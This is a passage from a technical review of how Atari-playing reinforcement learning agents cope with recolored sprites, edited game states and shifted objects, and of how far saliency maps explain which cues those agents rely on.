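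IMPALA stands out in Breakout, where it kept about a quarter of its lead over random play after the paddle and ball changed color. It also lost the least in Freeway. Blüml and colleagues suggest that this robustness may come from gathering experience from many copies of the game, correcting for slightly outdated experience, and updating the policy more smoothly.

The comparison can't separate these causes because IMPALA uses a more complex network than the standard one and its agents come from a different source than the DQN agents. Blüml and colleagues also describe their PPO agents' network as the standard Atari network in the main text but as IMPALA-style in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the network alone doesn't explain IMPALA's advantage, because PPO fell to 4 points in the same test. IMPALA did no better than the others in Boxing and Riverraid.

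The i-DQN agents coped best with the new player character in Amidar, losing only 21% of their score, but they lost 90% when the enemies became pigs, a change that raised PPO's score. They were also hurt most by red bricks and missing mountains. This could mean that i-DQN makes agents rely more on parts of the screen other than the player character. But the results cover only a few trained networks per algorithm, and networks trained in the same way can end up relying on different cues by chance.

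More training doesn't seem to help, at least in Freeway. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames. Their score fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when all the cars were the same color. The 2025 agents trained for 200 million frames, and their score fell from 31 to 25.

### Could the agents simply not see the objects?

Some of the recolored objects may have nearly vanished in the conversion to gray, as the blue Pong paddle would.

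Comparing each object's gray value with that of its background helps test this explanation. The original colors below come from the ALE's default palette. Black is exact, but Blüml and colleagues don't give the values of the reds they used, so the table includes a dark red and a brighter one as examples.

| Object | Original color | Gray | New color | Gray | Background gray | Distance from background |
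|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, pink car | 228, 111, 111 | 146 | Black | 0 | 142 | 4 → 142 |
| Freeway, red car | 167, 26, 26 | 68 | Black | 0 | 142 | 74 → 142 |
| Freeway, light green car | 180, 231, 117 | 203 | Black | 0 | 142 | 61 → 142 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball | 200, 72, 72 | 110 | Dark red (148, 0, 0) | 44 | 0 | 110 → 44 |
| Boxing, player | 214, 214, 214 | 214 | Dark red (148, 0, 0) | 44 | 132 | 82 → 88 |
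| Boxing, player | 214, 214, 214 | 214 | Brighter red (200, 72, 72) | 110 | 132 | 82 → 22 |

**Freeway.** Black cars are easier to see than the original ones, so poor visibility can't explain the losses here. The road has a gray value of 142, and black, at 0, is the farthest value from it on the scale. In the original game, the pink car is only four levels from the road, so agents train with one nearly invisible car throughout. Merging consecutive frames trims the edges of a dark moving car but doesn't erase it, because the cars are several pixels wide and move only a little between frames.

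Delfosse and colleagues also found direct evidence that agents can learn from the altered picture. PPO agents trained on the single-colored cars from the start scored 32.7, slightly more than agents trained and tested on the original.

Breakout's original paddle and ball are already red, so the variant must use a different shade. Otherwise the agents' input and scores would not have changed. Even a dark red is 44 levels above the black background. Shrinking the frame blends the small ball with the black around it, but it does the same to the original ball. The IMPALA agents scored 76 points, which also suggests that the ball was visible, assuming they used the usual gray frames. Random play scores about one point, and an agent that couldn't see the ball would do little better.

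The agents may therefore have learned to track a ball of a particular brightness. Each filter in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of pixels, adds a constant and sets any negative result to zero. If the ball becomes less than half as bright, it contributes less than half as much to the sum, so a filter that used to detect it may output zero.

The brick colors are more alike in grayscale than they look on the screen. From top to bottom, the six rows have gray values of about 110, 129, 131, 148, 124 and 85. If HackAtari paints them all in the top row's red, no row changes by more than 38 levels. With the dark red, they would change by 41 to 104 levels. It is much more surprising that this variant is harmless if the red was dark, so the missing color values matter.

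Boxing is harder to settle. Retrogames.cz's *Boxing (Atari 2600)* describes two boxers seen from above, one white and one black. The agent controls the white one, which is 82 levels lighter than the green floor. A dark red boxer would stand out just as clearly, but a brighter red one would differ from the floor by only 22 levels, so poor visibility may be part of the problem.

Another possible explanation is that the network distinguishes the boxers by whether they are lighter or darker than the floor. Both reds are darker than the floor, like the black opponent, so such a network would classify both boxers as opponents. Recoloring the white boxer a light blue that is still brighter than the floor would help separate this explanation from general sensitivity to color.

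In Riverraid, the original water has a gray value of about 64 and the banks about 132. If the new colors bring those values close together, the agents may not be able to see where the river ends. This variant produced some of the largest losses in the table, but without the new color values, we can't tell whether a brittle policy or a low-contrast image caused them.

### Games rewritten so that anything can be redrawn

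JAXtari removes many of HackAtari's limits by replacing the original games. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 of them in Python, with the rules separate from the code that draws the screen. A researcher can replace a character's image file or change a color without looking for the right byte in memory. In Kangaroo, for example, JAXtari can turn the ladders into ropes or move them, which HackAtari can't do because their positions aren't in the console's memory.

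The many possible visual changes include turning Freeway's chicken into a frog and its cars into bicycles, turning Frostbite's polar bear into a tiger, and changing the court surface in Tennis. Delfosse and colleagues also provide a separate set of images that replaces every character with a plain colored rectangle while leaving the rules unchanged. The set is for users who don't have a license for the original games, but it would also make a demanding cosmetic test.

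Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three training runs per game, and then ran each agent ten times on each modification. Sprite swaps that preserved the gameplay broke agents in several games. This extends HackAtari's results to new drawings, since HackAtari could only recolor objects or reuse existing ones. They chart the results for individual modifications without listing the scores, so precise comparisons with the HackAtari numbers aren't possible.

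The test has two limitations. The researchers turned off the random repetition of actions that Blüml and colleagues used, and their agents always took the action they rated highest. Both choices make play more predictable, which may let agents rely more on fixed routines. The 15 games also include Montezuma's Revenge, in which PPO rarely finds any reward, so its performance change there is weak evidence about the effect of the new picture.

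Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests of generalization because they change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play. They therefore recommend reporting visual changes separately from changes to movement, rewards and difficulty.

Even modifications that seem purely visual need checking:

- In Kangaroo, their sample code replaces coconuts with fireballs, but the fireballs are larger and therefore harder to dodge.
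- In Beam Rider, one modification draws every type of enemy as the same white saucer. The rules stay the same, but the player can no longer tell the enemies apart by sight.
- In Tennis, another swaps the colors of the two players. All the information is still there, but a person would probably start by watching the wrong player too.
- Also in Tennis, a grayscale court could serve as a control. If the modification uses the same color weights as the preprocessing, the network's input won't change, and neither should the score.

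Researchers can't yet use JAXtari to repeat most of the HackAtari tests in the table. As of October 2026, it doesn't include Boxing or Star Gunner, and it has no modifications for Amidar or Riverraid. However, it allows a more precise Breakout test. HackAtari changes the paddle and the ball together, so its results don't show which of them the agents failed to recognize. In JAXtari, researchers can set the exact color of the ball, the paddle and the bricks separately.

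## What do edits to the game state reveal?

Recoloring an object tests whether an agent can still pick it out. It reveals little about how the agent uses that object, for instance whether a Pong agent follows the ball or something else that moves with it. Experimenters test this by editing the game's latent state, for example by moving or removing an enemy.

Witty and colleagues value such edits because they change one thing at a time, before the game starts. A researcher could also create unusual situations by letting a person play for a while and then handing the game to the agent, but by then the player, the enemies and the board would all have changed, so a bad result would have many possible causes.

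Editing the game state also changes the image, which is the network's only input. In the maze game Amidar, filled lines appear in every game, but the network has never received an image in which one line is filled and nothing else has happened yet. If the agent fails on that board, unfamiliar colors and shapes can't be the cause, but an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar shapes could be.

### Repetition, interpolation and extrapolation

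In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of lines patrolled by five enemies and scores by covering each segment for the first time. Witty and colleagues sort the states of such a game by whether the agent, or any other player, could reach them.

| Type of generalization | States it covers | Example in Amidar |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Those the agent normally meets from the usual start | Any moment on its own route |
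| Interpolation | Those it doesn't normally meet but another way of playing could reach | A position from a person's game |
| Extrapolation | Those the rules allow but no play from the usual start can reach | A new game with one segment already filled |

An agent generalizes well over a group of states if it meets two conditions in every one of them. Let v̂(s) be the network's estimate of the future score from state s, v_π(s) the score the agent's policy actually earns from there on average, and v*(s) the most that any policy could earn. The conditions are

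$$|\hat{v}(s) - v_\pi(s)| < \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) < \beta$$

where δ and β are small thresholds. In words, the agent must predict its own score accurately and must play nearly as well as possible. For interpolation and extrapolation, the definitions also require both conditions to hold after any available first action, not just the one the agent prefers.

These definitions fit agents like DQN, which estimate future scores. They are strict, since an agent that played perfectly but misjudged its future score would fail them. In their experiments, Witty and colleagues measured the error in the estimate and the total reward separately.

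A small grid game illustrates the need for extrapolation. An agent could store a separate number for every square and action. After enough exploration, it would have visited every reachable square, so it would pass the tests of repetition and interpolation by looking up stored answers. Most people wouldn't call that generalizing, but only a test on an unreachable square would expose the problem. Unreachable states also help outside testers, who often don't know which reachable states an agent visited in training.

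### Five edits to the Amidar board

Witty and colleagues rebuilt Amidar as a program called Intervenidar, in which an experimenter can set the position of every character and the condition of all 88 line segments. By default, the enemies follow a fixed timetable, as they appear to in the original.

The agent was a Double DQN with a "dueling" network, which estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds. Its training replayed the most surprising experiences more often. It received the usual four gray frames and trained until its score leveled off, at about 50 million actions. Every game began from the same position.

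The researchers then made five kinds of edit, always before play began. They trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of edited board to see what score was possible there.

| Edit | Benchmark agent's score, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment in a random place | 94% |
| Shift one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
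| Fill one to four segments that don't touch | 77% |
| Start the player in a random place, away from the enemies | 90% |

The agent trained on the ordinary board did worst when the researchers filled segments or moved the player's start. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without covering any segments. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, even though this left the level slightly closer to completion.

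The agent also overestimated its future score in unfamiliar states. On the ordinary board, its errors were small and about equally often too high and too low. In states away from its own route, reachable or not, its estimates were always too high, and the error was largest where it scored worst. That last pattern follows partly from how the error is defined, as the estimate v̂(s) minus the actual value v_π(s). If the estimate stays the same while the agent stands still, the error grows by exactly the score it loses. However, the estimates didn't fall as far as the scores, so a high estimate doesn't show that the agent can play well from that state.

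Witty and colleagues also compared the network's last-layer outputs on edited boards with those on training states. The outputs differed most for filled segments and moved starts, the edits that did the most harm. This suggests that the network wasn't simply responding to those boards as it would to familiar ones.

Games started from unreachable states ended sooner than those started from reachable ones, and the agent's estimates were further off. To produce the reachable states, the researchers took positions from games played by four people and by other trained agents, or forced the agent to make 10 or 20 random moves in the middle of its own game.

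### Were the edited boards harder?

A benchmark agent trained with random starting positions reached 90% of the baseline score, so the edited game is nearly as rewarding as the original. The ordinary agent's collapse in that game must come mainly from its policy. The 77% for filled segments is a less reliable guide to how rewarding the edited game is. Filling four of the 88 segments removes less than 5% of them, so much of the remaining shortfall may reflect how well that particular training run went. Shifting an enemy can make the game harder, since a route that used to be safe may now run into it.

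The low figure for enemy removal, 14%, must come from the benchmark agent's training, which Witty and colleagues don't explain. The board can't have become six or seven times harder. Moves in this game have fixed outcomes, and the enemies follow the same schedule whatever the player does, so the ordinary agent could make exactly the same moves as on the full board. It would cover the same segments, meet no additional enemies, and score at least as much, leaving aside any bonus for catching enemies.

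This makes the benchmark useless as a target for the enemy-removal test, because an agent could lose 80% of its score when enemies disappear and still beat the benchmark. The argument about repeating the same moves provides a better standard. If the ordinary agent scores less with fewer enemies, the loss comes entirely from choosing different moves.

Witty and colleagues then tried to train agents that handled the edits better. Starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the scores on the edited boards. With a shifted enemy, the agent trained this way came close to the benchmark. Halving the size of the network's later layers also helped, and stopping training earlier helped slightly.

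All of these agents were variants of DQN, so the results don't show how policy-gradient agents would handle the same boards. Witty and colleagues state their focus on deep Q-networks in the 2021 version of the study, published in the journal *Applied AI Letters*.

### Rearranged Breakout boards

Foley and colleagues tested policy-gradient agents in Toybox, their editable version of Breakout. One PPO agent, trained for 10 million steps, averaged 407 points, and another, trained for 50 million, averaged 777. Clearing both levels earns 864. The researchers then gave the agents edited boards, with 30 attempts at each, one life per attempt and a limit of four minutes.

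Good Breakout players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and destroys many of them quickly. Mnih and colleagues made the well-known suggestion that their agent had learned this strategy. To test it, Foley and colleagues took each brick in turn and removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion. An agent that aims for tunnels should hit that last brick quickly, wherever it is.

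The agent with less training tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the other sent it to the center column, whatever the board looked like. The median time to hit a brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. The agents could dig a tunnel, but only where they usually sent the ball, so an observer watching ordinary games might easily mistake this for a more general strategy.

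The agents did much better when Foley and colleagues changed the ball's starting angle. The researchers tried 72 angles, including many that never occur at the start of a normal game. Apart from horizontal launches, which never reach the paddle or the bricks, both agents usually resumed play, though their scores varied widely. The agent with more training cleared the level at least once from every playable angle, but it sometimes got stuck hitting the ball straight up and down, which a person would be unlikely to keep doing.

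One reason for the difference from Amidar may be how long the edit lasts. An unusual launch angle matters only until the agent returns the ball, whereas a filled segment stays on the Amidar board until the end of the level.

By 2019, Toybox also included Amidar and Space Invaders. Foley and colleagues used Amidar to test whether an A2C agent had learned to avoid enemies. They started the enemies close to the player and compared the usual fixed routes with other movement patterns, including one in which enemies chase the player on sight. At first the agent did surprisingly well because it used up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies safely. Without jumps, it died quickly under every pattern except the fixed routes. Foley and colleagues conclude that such agents may have memorized the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

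However, the comparison is unfair to the agent. As Foley and colleagues point out, a repositioned enemy that follows the timetable jumps straight back to its scheduled place. The agent therefore faced enemies at close range only under the other ways of moving, where a careful player would also have been in more danger. Changing how enemies move changes the game's rules as well as its state.

### A raised paddle and a wall in the middle

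In an earlier set of Breakout tests, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (*Schema Networks*, 2017) trained A3C agents on the standard layout and then ran them on new layouts without further training. Some agents received only the picture, while others also received maps marking the shapes on the screen and the parts of the paddle.

For comparison, the researchers built a Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick. It then plans by working backward from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The network received a list of objects instead of an image.

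| Layout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and maps | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| One group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network's scores show that an agent can play the new layouts using what it learned on the old one. It averaged 36.33 on the standard layout, and raising the paddle or adding a wall lowered that score little or not at all. The raised paddle is also the cleanest test for A3C, because the player's task hardly changes. The other layouts require the player to aim differently or to decide which ball to save first.

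These results are weak evidence that A3C lost a skill it once had. Kansky and colleagues don't report its score on the standard layout, so the results can't show a drop. They trained it for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what Blüml and colleagues' agents received, so it may never have played well. The averages also cover only the best two of five training runs, with standard deviations of up to 20 points. With the raised paddle, the apparent benefit of the maps is well within that spread.

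A further experiment by Kansky and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They made some brick colors add a point and others subtract one, placed the colors at random, and trained both systems until they stopped improving. In the test, all the bricks that added a point were on one side, so a player who had learned what each color meant would aim there. The Schema Network averaged 5.77, against −3.80 for A3C with the picture only and 1.55 for A3C with the maps. The spread is again wide, but this time unfinished training is a less likely explanation for A3C's low scores.

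### Does a Pong agent follow the ball?

In Pong, the console moves the opponent's paddle toward the ball's height, with a short delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded both heights during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, without looking at the ball.

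In Pong, one policy could move the agent's paddle up or down toward the height of the ball, and another toward the height of the opponent's paddle. The two policies choose different actions only when the agent's paddle is between those two heights, which rarely matters because the heights are so close. If they are spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which the paddle moves, a correlation of 0.996 between them implies a typical gap of about 4 pixels, apart from any constant offset. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so both policies usually return the ball, and the score gives training little basis for favoring the one that follows the ball.

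Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut after converting an object-centric agent's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue.

Another edit made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. The agents hadn't trained on this version. PPO agents that received pixels had averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 21 in the ordinary game, but now played about as well as random button presses. DQN agents and the object-centric agent failed in a similar way.

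Hiding the opponent removes information, so the change isn't purely cosmetic, but a player can manage without it. Delfosse and colleagues trained another object-centric agent with the opponent deleted from its list of objects. This agent averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game and could also play the version with the hidden opponent. Separately, they gave agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and these agents didn't come to rely on the opponent either.

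The pixel agents might fail the hidden-opponent test only because a screen with one paddle is unfamiliar. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" variant avoids this problem by keeping both paddles visible. After the opponent returns the ball, its paddle stays still until the agent hits the ball back. This changes the rules for the opponent, but the ball flies as before and the agent still has to meet it. A policy that follows e would wait at the height where the opponent last hit the ball, and would miss unless the ball arrived near there.

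Blüml and colleagues report that most agents went from winning to losing. DQN fell from 19 points to −15, PPO from 18 to −15, i-DQN from 19 to −18 and MDQN from 20 to −16. A score of −15 means losing by about 21 points to 6. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, and the confidence intervals overlap. Its lower score in the ordinary game doesn't explain the small drop, because C51 scored even lower there and still fell from 5 to −13. Perhaps IMPALA's agents followed the ball, but the study can't show whether that came from the algorithm, the larger network or chance.

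PPO agents can learn the game with the frozen paddle. In the earlier HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6 on this variant, while those trained on it from the start scored 18.1. The later PPO agents trained for 20 times as many frames and did no better in the zero-shot test.

The evidence that agents use the shortcut is strongest for the object-centric agent, because its decision tree shows the comparison between the paddles. For pixel agents, the evidence is two failures that would be expected if they used the shortcut. A moving ball with a frozen opponent never occurs in training, so unfamiliarity could contribute here too. A more direct test would place the opponent's paddle at random heights and record whether the agent's paddle goes to the same height.

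### Shields moved by one pixel

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind three shields that block shots from both the player and the aliens. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields one or three pixels to the right, a change that people often don't notice.

| Agent | Original | Shields moved 1 pixel | Shields moved 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
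| MDQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |

DQN lost more than two-thirds of its score after a one-pixel shift, and i-DQN lost about as much after a three-pixel shift. PPO and IMPALA showed no clear loss from either. The one-pixel result should be read with some caution because scores in this game vary a lot. DQN's confidence interval runs from 2,305 to 7,020 on the original game and from 949 to 2,302 on the altered one, so the intervals are only three points apart. With a three-pixel shift, all three DQN-type agents lost far more than the margin of error.

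The pipeline shrinks the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, so a one-pixel shift becomes about half a pixel. In the network's input, this mainly changes the gray values along the shields' edges.

The shift also affects play. A shot that used to pass just beside a shield may now hit it, and a spot that was safe may be exposed. An agent that always fires from the same few places could lose points this way even if its network responded to the shifted image as before. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could draw the shields one pixel to the side while leaving the real ones in place, and then move the real ones while drawing them in their original position.

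PPO may hardly use the shields, so its steady score doesn't prove that it handles them well. When Foley and colleagues removed some or all of the shields in their own version of Space Invaders, the agent kept to the same parts of the screen. They also found that random moves earn a fairly good score in that version. In the original game, however, Delfosse and colleagues saw PPO's average score fall from 724 to 496 without the shields.

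Moving the player has equally mixed effects. When Blüml and colleagues swapped the two fighters' positions in Boxing, DQN fell from 92 points to 47 and C51 from 77 to −16, while IMPALA stayed at 94. In Bowling, shifting the player changed no agent's average by more than six points.

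## Can saliency maps show which cues an agent relies on?

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the game screen that estimates how much each part influenced the agent's output. It covers the whole screen at once without changing the game, whereas editing the game tests one cue at a time and requires someone to suspect that cue first. Researchers have used such maps to argue that agents aim, track targets and dig tunnels, and that some agents rely on the wrong cues.

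### Blurring the picture or tracing the output back

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by perturbing the picture. They blurred a small patch, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed. For a frame I and a patch centered at (i, j), the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a mask that is strongest at the center of the patch and fades out around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the patch is then

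$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j))\|^2$$

where π_u is the list of numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 extra runs of the network for one 80 × 80 frame. They made a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the future score.

Blurring the patch mostly removes detail, so the network no longer gets the ball's exact position. Covering the patch with a gray square would be simpler, but it would add new edges and a new color. However, blurring a uniform area changes nothing, so the middle of an empty black background always has a saliency of zero. A blur-based map therefore could not have predicted the failures in KAGE-Bench when a black background turned purple.

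The other approach works backward from the output. The simplest version takes the gradient, meaning how fast the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps are quick to compute but often look like scattered noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, usually gives a cleaner picture. It divides the output among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

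$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and q_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. If neuron j has a relevance of 8 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevance of an object's pixels can be added up. But LRP never runs the network on a changed picture, and other rules would divide the relevance differently.

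### Agents that could read the answer off the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency method on agents they had deliberately given a shortcut. At the top of each frame, they added "hint pixels" that encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained new agents to copy the expert's moves. Control agents trained in the same way, but their hint pixels had random values. After 3 million frames, both kinds of agent scored at least as well as the human baselines in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

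The maps also helped non-experts. Thirty-one students watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. When asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 11 chose the control agent before seeing the maps and 18 chose it afterward. Eight still chose the hint-reading agent. Part of the improvement could come from a second viewing, but many students explained their change of mind by citing the saliency on the hint pixels.

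This was an easy case because the planted cue was at the top of the screen, away from anything that mattered to the game, and the researchers knew where it was. Most real shortcuts involve objects that a good player would also use.

A map of an ordinary Pong agent is much harder to read. Greydanus and colleagues trained an A3C agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves.

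The agent could also be following the ball closely and still show little saliency there, because the formula blurs only the current frame. The network's LSTM memory still holds information from earlier frames, in which the ball was sharp, and the agent could work out the ball's position from that.

High saliency can also mislead. Blüml and colleagues point out that maps for PPO agents in Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents seem to use everything a person would. But such agents lose badly once the opponent's paddle stops moving with the ball.

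### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 46 such claims in 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

One of those three concerned Ms. Pac-Man. The maps suggested that an agent had memorized positions along its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside that route, and the agent went past without eating it. Many of the other claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another is that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance".

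Atrey and colleagues also object to the blurring. Blurring one patch normally creates a frame that no game state would produce, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its behavior in the game. They therefore edited the game state in Toybox, let the program draw the new frame, and checked whether the saliency changed as it should if the original explanation were right. They used A2C agents and three kinds of map: blur-based maps, gradient-based maps, and object maps, which are made by hiding one object at a time behind the background color.

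In Breakout, the gap in a half-dug brick wall often has high saliency, which seems to show that the agent aims at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues slid the brick pattern sideways, saliency around the tunnel became weaker as it moved left and stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern, so the saliency depended on where the tunnel was. This test measured saliency but not the agent's behavior. Foley and colleagues tested behavior using nearly finished tunnels, and their agents kept sending the ball to a favorite part of the screen wherever the tunnel was.

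In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score display to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward differed from normal in every case, usually because it died early, and numbers that jumped around did the most damage. The saliency of the score display hardly changed.

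The map highlighted a part of the screen that a person would ignore while playing, and changing that part did affect the agent's play. But the map couldn't show which changes would make the agent play worse.

In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed to have higher saliency, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency on the object maps ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04.

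Atrey and colleagues describe this as no correlation, which is slightly too strong for the blur-based maps. In those maps, all five correlations between an enemy's distance and its salience were negative in ordinary play, ranging from −0.19 to −0.32, so nearer enemies tended to be a little more salient. Moving the enemies had a clear effect on salience for only one of them, and that effect was small. An observer could therefore have seen a real pattern in the maps and still been wrong about its cause.

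These tests cover two games and one training method. They show that plausible readings of saliency maps often fail, not that the maps are always wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them.

### Adding up saliency object by object

Beylier and colleagues designed their study to address that criticism. They measured the relevance of each object instead of judging single maps by eye, then recolored objects to test their inferences. For each agent, they computed LRP maps on the same 50 inputs, labeled every pixel by the object it belonged to, and added up each object's relevance. In Breakout, the objects were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score. Because the inputs stayed the same throughout training, any change in an object's share of the relevance had to come from the network's weights.

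The A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents, ten of each, all had the same network design up to the output layer. Early in training, before the agents' scores improved noticeably, saliency shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle in all four methods. Later, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. Skill doesn't explain this difference, because QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, while DQN leveled off at about 200.

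Beylier and colleagues add up relevance over all of an object's pixels, and a full brick wall has about 70 times as many pixels as the paddle and ball together. Relevance spread evenly over the objects would therefore go mostly to the bricks, so a 60% share doesn't mean that a DQN agent uses the bricks more than the ball. The comparison between 60% and 20% is more meaningful because the bricks are the same size for every agent.

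If the shares reflect what the agents use, new brick colors should hurt DQN and QR-DQN much more than A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues tested this after every million training steps, with ten games per agent on each version. The recoloring ruined the performance of DQN and QR-DQN but barely hurt A2C and PPO. The control change, to the score display and the wall, harmed none of the four.

That control is also some evidence against an older claim in Atrey and colleagues' survey, that DQN bases its estimates in Breakout partly on the pixels of the displayed score. If it did, recoloring the score should have done some damage. But the control doesn't rule the claim out, because recolored digits may still be readable, and in Amidar the harm came from changing the number.

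The map placed most of PPO's relevance on objects other than the bricks. This also fits a result from another laboratory, where the performance of Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents collapsed when the ball and paddle turned red.

To find the cause of the difference, Beylier and colleagues then trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with replay buffers holding between 100 and 1 million steps. These agents learn from the past play stored in the buffer, so they can reuse a rare but informative arrangement of bricks many times. With large buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recolored bricks. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, which differ in many ways, but it used only three agents per setting. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, so the buffer probably isn't the whole explanation.

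Another check used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant the agent earned points only with the first ball, and in the other it was also rewarded for returning the second. The rewards changed which ball had the larger share of relevance. When the agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with the larger share.

The results don't depend entirely on LRP. Gradient maps, blur-based maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, all gave the bricks a large share of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN. SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share in A2C and PPO, perhaps because its noise spreads relevance from the ball and score to the bricks.

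LRP's sharper focus on objects, which Beylier and colleagues count in its favor, is a less convincing reason for choosing it. In the custom Pong games, the other three methods placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, but an agent may really depend on the background, as the zero-shot tests with new backgrounds suggest. A map that ignores the background is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

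### Why did red bricks leave another DQN unharmed?

The result was different with HackAtari's red bricks, where Blüml and colleagues' DQN agents played as well as they did on the original wall. Their i-DQN agents lost 60% of their lead over random play. C51 fell 44%, from 41 points to 23, but the confidence intervals overlap. PPO is the only method that had the same result in both studies, and neither found that the color change harmed it.

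The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Beylier and colleagues | Blüml and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New brick color | Not stated | Red for every row |
| Length of training | Not stated | 200 million frames |
| Source of DQN agents | Trained with the Stable-Baselines3 library | Downloaded already trained |
| DQN's usual score | About 200 | 123 |
| Test software | Gymnasium | Gym 0.26.2, ALE 0.8.1 |
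| Random repetition of actions | Not stated | A quarter of the time |
| DQN's score on new bricks | Close to 0 | 144 |

Color is the simplest explanation. In the gray frames that the agents receive, HackAtari's red may be close to the original brick colors, while Beylier and colleagues may have chosen colors that differ much more. That could explain why their DQN agents failed and the others didn't, but not the results within HackAtari, where DQN and i-DQN faced the same red wall.

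Replay buffer size probably doesn't explain the difference between the agents. Beylier and colleagues' standard buffer held 100,000 steps, while Mnih and colleagues' original DQN stored a million frames. If the downloaded agents followed the original recipe, their larger buffer should have made them depend on the bricks more. Skill doesn't separate the robust agents from the fragile ones either. MDQN scored slightly more than i-DQN on the original wall but showed no clear loss on the red one.

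Training with randomly repeated actions may have made the downloaded agents more robust. An agent whose moves aren't always carried out has less use for a fixed routine tied to the brick pattern and more reason to follow the ball. This again doesn't explain i-DQN's results, since it was trained with the same repetition.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each of a DQN's outputs combines the value of the situation with the value of a particular action in it. The remaining bricks are a good guide to how many points are still available, so they should affect these estimates. If recoloring the bricks red lowers every action's estimate by 10 points, the same action still has the highest estimate and the agent plays exactly as before, but if it lowers the estimates unevenly, the agent may choose the wrong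 move. Two DQN agents could therefore have equally large shares of saliency on the bricks and react quite differently to a new color.

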